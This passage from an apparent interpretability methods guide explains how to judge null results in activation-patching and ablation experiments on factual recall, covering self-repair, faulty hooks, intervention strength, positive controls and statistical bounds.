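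The Obama neuron also responded to most misspellings of his name, and the Paris neuron responded to the city's name in several scripts. This suggests that the neurons identify a subject, not just a string of letters. But in the published list, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share one neuron, and Troy and Helen of Troy share another, so at least some of these neurons apparently respond to a shared part of the name.

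### Whether both findings can hold

An early neuron could identify the subject, and several later layers could then compute the requested attribute. Turning on the Obama neuron would start this process, but the model would still need the other layers to produce "Michelle". Yona and colleagues similarly interpret the neurons they studied as access points to facts distributed elsewhere in the network.

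On this account, restoring a single neuron could be enough to recover an answer. Removing that neuron might still change nothing, because other neurons may also identify the subject when its ordinary name is present.

There is not yet strong evidence for both findings in any one model. The entity-cell results are clearest in Qwen2.5 7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not test. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 40 of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test, and only five of those restored knowledge when activated. The evidence was also weaker in Qwen3 8B.

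Hochman and colleagues copied subject vectors from each path into a different prompt and checked whether the model could write out the subject's full name. This worked for only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The result is harder to fit with the idea that recall begins by identifying the subject, but it doesn't rule out entity cells, because the model may still have identified the subject in a form that this method can't read.

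Running both methods on the same facts in Qwen2.5 7B would be more informative. If the model still answers correctly on an alternative path that skips the layer containing the Obama neuron, the neuron isn't necessary. If every successful path includes that layer, the case for a common entry point becomes much stronger.

### Disabling layers together

A researcher should disable windows of layers as well as single layers, because a neighbouring layer may compensate for a disabled one. Even a wide window can miss a backup in a distant layer. In Llama, a window over layers 0 to 9 would cover the average main path but not the end of the average alternative path, near layer 14. The researcher should therefore also disable combinations of separate windows.

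Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find such combinations. They measure how much more a component matters once another set of components is missing. A version of their score for the loss of one answer is

growth = loss from disabling both − loss from the target alone − loss from the other alone

Suppose that disabling layers 3 to 7 lowers the logit difference by 0.2, disabling layers 12 to 16 lowers it by 0.1, and disabling both lowers it by 2.4, which is 2.1 more than the sum of the separate effects. Neither window looks important when disabled alone, but the answer depends on having at least one of them.

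Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact model can't always distinguish an inactive backup from an irrelevant component. Testing one window at a time can't solve this problem, however many facts are used. Testing all pairs can take a lot of compute, since a 32-layer model has 276 pairs of non-overlapping five-layer windows. Fixing one target window, such as layers 3 to 7, leaves only 20 others to pair with it.

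They tested the method on the smaller GPT-2 model, using the task in which John gives something to Mary. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

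The growth score identified the backups much better than measurements on the intact model did. Its accuracy was 0.941 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best of those measurements. To test whether any similar disruption would work as well, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that caused equal damage, and the accuracy fell to about 0.40. An experiment on factual recall needs a similar comparison, because disabling two windows may simply damage the model more than disabling one.

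The method is less reliable beyond this well-studied example. Across 12 further tests, growth agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate a layer, but it doesn't prove that the layer is a backup.

To measure repair directly, the researchers removed the main heads while holding the suspected backup heads at their original outputs. Holding the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their changed outputs had been compensating for the removal.

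Holding a higher layer at its original output can undo part of an intervention at the subject's tokens. For example, layer 6's original output may contain information it received from layer 4, so holding that output fixed while disabling layer 4 can restore some of what the intervention was meant to remove. Disabling both layers avoids this problem. Replacing the subject's whole vector in the higher layers shows how much of the answer still depends on the subject at that depth.

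A related comparison can test whether a proposed path omits a backup. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) compares the damage from removing a component in the full model with the damage from removing it in a stripped-down version that contains only the components named in an explanation. If the full model barely changes but the stripped-down one fails, something outside the explanation was compensating. In the Merkel example, a researcher could disable layer 4 in both an ordinary run and the isolated path. If only the isolated path stops producing "German", the ordinary run has another source for the answer, and adding the skipped layers back in groups would help locate it.

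## When nothing changes because the test could not show it

An intervention can produce no detectable change (a null result) because of self-repair inside the model or because of a problem with the experiment. If the code alters the wrong vector, or alters the right one too little, the model will still answer "Seattle". The checks below start with the easiest to run. If an experiment fails an early check, it has to be fixed before the later ones mean anything.

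### Checking that the activations changed

Researchers usually alter activations with hooks, short functions that run when the model reaches a chosen layer. A hook can fail silently, for example by editing a copy of a vector that the next layer never uses. It can also miss later generation steps when software reuses stored activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models can report changes to their own activations. The software processed a prompt once and then reused the results, and the hooks altered only that first pass. In one condition, Ferrara therefore applied the change again while the model processed the follow-up question.

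Two quick runs catch most of these faults. The first patches a layer with its own activations, which should change nothing. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which patches activations and blocks attention in a text encoder, this run gave a difference of exactly 0.0. The second replaces the same activations with zeros, which should usually change the output a lot. If both runs reproduce the original output exactly, the hook probably isn't working.

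If an intervention is meant to change something specific, the researcher should measure that too. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes an intervention that raised attention to function words, such as "the" and "of", by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters showed no significant improvement. Because attention had risen, this result counts against the idea that more attention to those words helps. In a third model, OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances between tokens offset losses at longer ones, so the average change was near zero even though the intervention had an effect.

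### Checking that the change was large enough

The size of a change means little until the researcher compares it with the difference between the vectors that real prompts produce. Suppose the vectors for the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower lie 20 units apart along a direction linked to their cities. Moving the Space Needle's vector 1 unit toward the Eiffel Tower's covers 5% of that distance, and the model would probably still answer "Seattle" even if its answer depended entirely on this direction.

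Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on Pythia models of six sizes at eight points in their training, then added a vector of length one along each probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the result was null: the effect on the answer was within the range that random directions produced. But the activations' component along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times with training and scale, so the same vector was a much smaller push, relative to the activations, in some models than in others. Xun also tried a range of strengths and found no response in the null cases, which makes a weak push a less likely explanation. Measuring strength in units of the activations' natural variation would have made the models easier to compare.

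An intervention can also be too strong. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool for swapping concepts in open models, comes with a warning that overshooting is easy in smaller models, where changing fewer layers was enough. An overshoot looks like a failure if the researcher counts only the intended answer. For both reasons, testing a series of increasing strengths is better than testing only one.

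*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* predicts that removing a Jacobian-lens direction will delete only a fraction of the corresponding concept. If so, an answer that survives the removal may depend on the rest of the concept. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that restoring activations is typically less sensitive than disrupting them, and recommend making restoration more sensitive by using pairs of prompts that differ in only a few respects.

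### Checking the token

Interventions usually target the subject, which can be the wrong place. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) examines facts that the prompt supplies, such as "My dog's name is Pepper". The researchers copied activations between this prompt and one with a different name, Rocky, and measured how much of the model's preference between the names switched. In two Qwen models, copying the vector at "dog" in the question recovered 0.00 of the switch at every layer, while copying the vector at the name recovered all of it at every layer before the late ones. The test covered only seven facts.

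If the researchers had instead copied the vector at "dog" in the opening statement, the experiment would certainly have shown no effect. The name comes after that word, so the vector there is identical in both prompts. They could have checked this beforehand by subtracting one vector from the other.

### When earlier tokens still hold the old subject

A more serious fault can occur when the subject appears early in a prompt and the researcher changes activations only at later tokens. For example, a researcher might test whether layers 10 to 15 recall the city in the prompt "The Space Needle is a famous tower. It is in the city of". The researcher runs the model on the same text with "Eiffel Tower" in place of "Space Needle", then copies the activations from layers 10 to 15 into the original run, but only for the second sentence.

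1. In layers 10 to 15, the vectors from "It" to "of" come from the Eiffel Tower run.
2. The vector at "le" still belongs to the Space Needle. Whatever layers 10 to 15 normally add there, they add as usual.
3. From layer 16 onwards, attention at "of" can read the vector at "le" and extract "Seattle".

The model could therefore answer "Seattle" whether layers 10 to 15 were entirely responsible for recalling the city or played no part in it. Testing more prompts will not fix this, because the unchanged answer results from the test's design. The same problem occurs in a conversation if the software keeps the activations from earlier messages and the hook changes only those for the newest question.

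Blocking one route may not be enough to keep information from reaching the answer. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) prevented the surrounding words from attending to a name, but the position producing the answer could still read the name directly. The models often gave a different form of the name that referred to the same entity. Restoring the surrounding words' attention in one or two layers was enough to pass on the information needed for exact copying. Blocking attention can therefore leave the route open if it misses a couple of layers.

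Changing the right token can also have little effect if the change is made in too late a layer. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of recall in several languages, reports that blocking the last token's attention to the subject damaged recall most in layers 10 to 20. If the last token has already received the necessary information from the subject by layer 20, replacing the subject's vector at layer 25 will do little, even if that vector was important in earlier layers.

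The researcher can fix this by changing the subject's vectors wherever it appears, from the chosen layer upwards, or by blocking the final token's attention to every unchanged copy of the subject. Replacing the vectors at every token goes too far, because it always produces the other prompt's answer. Before the run, the researcher can write down what answer each hypothesis predicts. If they all predict the same answer, such as "Seattle", the experiment needs a different design.

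### Checking that the outcome could move

Sometimes the model's state changes but the measure can't detect it. For example, log-probability barely changes once the right answer's probability is close to 1. If there are only two possible answers and the probability of the right one rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its log-probability rises by 0.009, while the logit difference rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial when asked whether its computation had changed. Its answers therefore distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones exactly at chance, scoring 0.500 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its stated confidence in those answers scored 0.647. A researcher who had recorded only the answers would have concluded that the change never reached the output.

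The task also has to suit the model. The review of the global workspace paper recommends testing two-step recall only on questions that the model can answer without written reasoning. If the output is unusable, the test has no result. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a study of how models learn the direction of causes, listed one condition as invalid rather than null because the scoring program could not read any of its output.

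### Running a positive control

A positive control is an intervention known to work, run with the same code, prompts and scoring as the intervention being tested. It checks the earlier steps together, so any published null result should include one.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check that its test could detect an effect. The researchers split activations into the part that Jacobian-lens directions could reconstruct and the remainder, then swapped each part separately. The model's acceptance rate was initially 0.467. Swapping the lens part left it between 0.450 and 0.467, while swapping the remainder reduced it to 0.000, as did swapping everything. The null result for the lens part is convincing because the same code, layers and prompts produced an effect when the remainder was swapped. Similarly, Anthropic's claim that simple recall survives without these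 directions is stronger because the same ablation ruined the answers to two-step questions.

Ferrara used a different kind of control, a copy of Qwen trained to report such interventions. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the altered runs used directions that were not in its training. This result rules out a broken procedure, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure would have detected a faint ability to report interventions, because a model that reports them perfectly is easy to detect.

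For factual recall, replacing all of the subject's starting vectors is a good check on the code because it is certain to work. The researcher should also run a milder control, such as restoring the subject's last vector at a layer where tracing has already found a moderate effect. If the procedure detects only the complete replacement, it is not sensitive enough to support a claim about one layer.

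*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens does poorly on GPT-2, but it had no positive control, such as a run on a model where the lens is known to work. Two tests showed that the code computed the formula correctly. The code's output matched the logit lens exactly when the Jacobian was set to leave vectors unchanged, and its gradients agreed with direct measurements to within about one part in a million. A positive control would have shown whether the fitting procedure was adequate, which is in doubt because changing one setting alone improved the early-layer results by up to 20 times.

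Sometimes researchers have no intervention known to work that they can use to check their test. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout predicted how settled an agent's next action was (rank correlation 0.771), but changing the activations there did no better than random changes. The researchers had no direction known to steer that model, and they limit their conclusion to the interventions they tried.

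### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose the experiment passes all these checks and an intervention changes none of 24 answers. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 24 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²⁴. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 24 this gives 11.7%. An intervention that works on one fact in nine could easily have produced the same result.

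| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same figures, which is easy to do in one's head.

The formula assumes independent trials. In the Jacobian-lens experiments, the 48 failed swaps of number words covered only 12 ordered pairs. If each pair succeeds or fails as a whole, the upper limit on the true success rate is 22% rather than 6%. An imperfect procedure also raises the limit. If it detects a positive control in only 60% of trials, and would detect the effect under test at the same rate, the limit after 24 failures rises from 11.7% to 11.7% / 0.6, or about 20%.

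### Why "not significant" is not "no effect"

Most measures of recall are continuous, and researchers usually use a significance test to check whether the average change differs from zero. A nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was small. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in models that call software tools, reports differences of 8.39 and 8.92 percentage points in how often a Llama model acted unsafely. After correction for 174 comparisons, the intervals around both estimates included zero, but estimates that large should not be described as no effect.

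To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher has to decide how small is too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing and justifying this threshold before seeing the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the effect's 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus the threshold. The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

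*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a threshold of 5 percentage points, because the differences of practical interest were 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for thresholds of 3 and 7 points. In a recall experiment, a researcher can set the threshold relative to the positive control. If replacing the subject shifts the logit difference by 4, the researcher might ignore any shift smaller than 5% of that, or 0.2.

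Now suppose that the change in logit difference varies between facts with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of facts. These invented results show why significance and size are separate questions:

| Facts | Average change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.39 | −0.15 to 0.35 | Not significant, but too uncertain to call negligible |
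| 441 | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 | −0.07 to 0.17 | Not significant, and negligible |
| 2,500 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Significant, but negligible |

A researcher can predict the problem in the first row before running the experiment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, uses the standard formula for the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error. With 100 facts, the standard error is 0.15, so the smallest such effect is 2.8 × 0.15 = 0.42, about twice the threshold. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 441 facts.

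That study set no thresholds in advance and instead reports the smallest range that each result supports. The researchers call these ranges exclusion bounds, not proof of equivalence. One replication excluded only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, so they treat it as inconclusive. By this standard, Xun's term "null-equivalent" is too strong, because it means that an effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones, which is a failure to find a difference.

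A bound can also be very tight partly because the models' answers hardly varied. Ferrara's pooled score over 11,216 pairs of trials was 0.5007, with an upper bound of 0.5015. If the answers had been an even mix of yes and no, the standard error would have been about 0.0033, too large for so tight a bound. The models' answers must therefore have varied very little, as Qwen's did. The result is still good evidence that their answers carried almost no information about the change.

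### No effect, no relation and no explanation

A negative finding can also be about the relation between the effects of two interventions. Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where to edit a fact, although both procedures had large effects. The strength of such a finding depends on the number of facts and on how reliably each quantity was measured. A measured correlation of zero over 20 facts is compatible with true correlations from −0.44 to 0.44. Over 652 facts, the range narrows to about −0.08 to 0.08.

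A failed search for an explanation is a different kind of negative finding. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how the MLPs of Pythia 2.8B recall which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, with prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

Much of the project succeeded, and the results mostly fitted the three-stage account. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the name into a vector from which a probe can read the sport. The researchers could still recover the sport after disabling attention at the name from layer 2 onwards. But they could not explain how the five MLPs do the lookup.

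The researchers tested two main ideas. The simpler was that individual neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and add everything the model knows about him in a single step. If so, the same neurons should matter for each fact about Jordan. But when they replaced neurons one at a time, a neuron's effect on one fact had little correlation with its effect on another. The MLPs also depended on each other's outputs, which would not be necessary if the model added the facts in a single step.

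The other idea was that the early MLPs scramble each name into a distinctive code with no meaning, and the later ones look the code up. If so, a probe should be unable to read an athlete's sport from the code. But the probe's accuracy on new athletes improved throughout the layers that were supposed to do the scrambling. The researchers rejected the strong form of this idea but thought a weaker version might be partly right, because the vectors for other Michaels and other Jordans could not fully account for the vector for "Michael Jordan".

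These results count against two specific explanations but don't rule out others, and Nanda and colleagues say there are many possible hypotheses. They also give a reason for pessimism. A name gives almost no clue to a person's sport, so there is no rule for the network to learn and little reason for meaningful intermediate steps to form. Small networks that they trained on random labels were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew all the training data. They left those experiments out of the published series because the results were uniformly negative, so readers can't judge how thorough the experiments were.

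In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and took them as a reason to pursue other approaches. He thought the project had taken much longer than it should have, but he still considered its circuit analysis one of the studies of factual recall he trusted most, while admitting bias. His assessment seems fair. The project located the lookup in a few layers, and that finding holds even though the project failed to explain those layers.

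### Whether a null carries over to another model

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested how well methods developed on a few models work on others. They used up to 36 models from 14 families on 11 tasks, including naming a country's capital. One method builds a function vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples, then adds it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. Another takes a task vector from a prompt with examples and uses it to replace a layer's activation on a prompt without them. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached a given fraction of the accuracy obtained with five examples in the prompt.

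| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after a search over settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination. With default settings, function vectors fell short of the halfway mark in 53% of cases, and searching over strengths and numbers of heads cut this to 24%. More than half of the apparent failures were therefore due to the settings, though some of the improvement is probably luck, because the search could cover 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model with only 50 test questions per task.

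For capitals in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, whereas about ten had been enough in GPT-J. Someone who copied the GPT-J setting would have found no effect in Mistral. The best layer also varied widely between models, and in some models the vector had no effect at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' depth, number of heads or other design features that explained the differences.

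A null result can disappear when attention heads are tested one at a time. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of misleading shortcuts in physics questions, found a large effect (a score of 1.87) from disabling selected heads in layer 16 of Qwen2.5 7B. A similar test in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen scored only 0.086, and an initial test in layer 21 of a Llama model also found no effect. The researchers then tested Llama's heads individually in layers 19 to 21, and a single head in layer 21 scored 1.847. They call this result exploratory, and it needs confirmation on new questions because they chose the head by searching. The DeepSeek model has not had a similar head-by-head search.

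A null result can also depend on how strictly researchers define success. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a search over layers and intervention strengths found no cases in which the model both detected an inserted concept and named it. But the paper cites other work in which large open models detected that something was wrong without identifying it.

Choe and colleagues found that early attention plays a larger role in factual recall in Qwen than in GPT models, so a null result for early attention in GPT-2 would be a poor guide to what happens in Qwen. A null result from another model is a reason to run a test but can't replace it. The test should include a new search for layers and strengths and a new positive control.

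### Causes of a null and the claims they allow

| Possible cause | Test that would reveal it | Claim that remains allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The code changed nothing | Compare vectors before and after, and replace the activations with zeros | None about the model |
| The change was too small or too large | Repeat at several strengths, measured against natural variation | No effect at the strengths tested |
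| Wrong token | Repeat at the other tokens of the subject and at any token that states the answer | No effect at that token |
| Later layers could read the old subject elsewhere | Write down what each hypothesis predicts, then change or block every copy of the subject | None about where the model recalls the fact |
| The outcome could not move | Use a continuous measure and a positive control | That particular measure did not change |
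| Opposite effects cancelled out | Look at each fact or group of facts separately | No average effect |
| Too few independent facts | Compare the confidence interval with the smallest effect that matters | Effects outside the interval are unlikely |
| Self-repair | Disable the layer together with possible backups | The answer does not require that layer while the others are intact |
| The model differs from the one in earlier work | Search layers and strengths again in the new model | No effect in this model with these settings |
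| The effect is absent or negligible | All the checks above, plus an equivalence test on new facts | Any effect is below the stated threshold for these facts, layers and this model |
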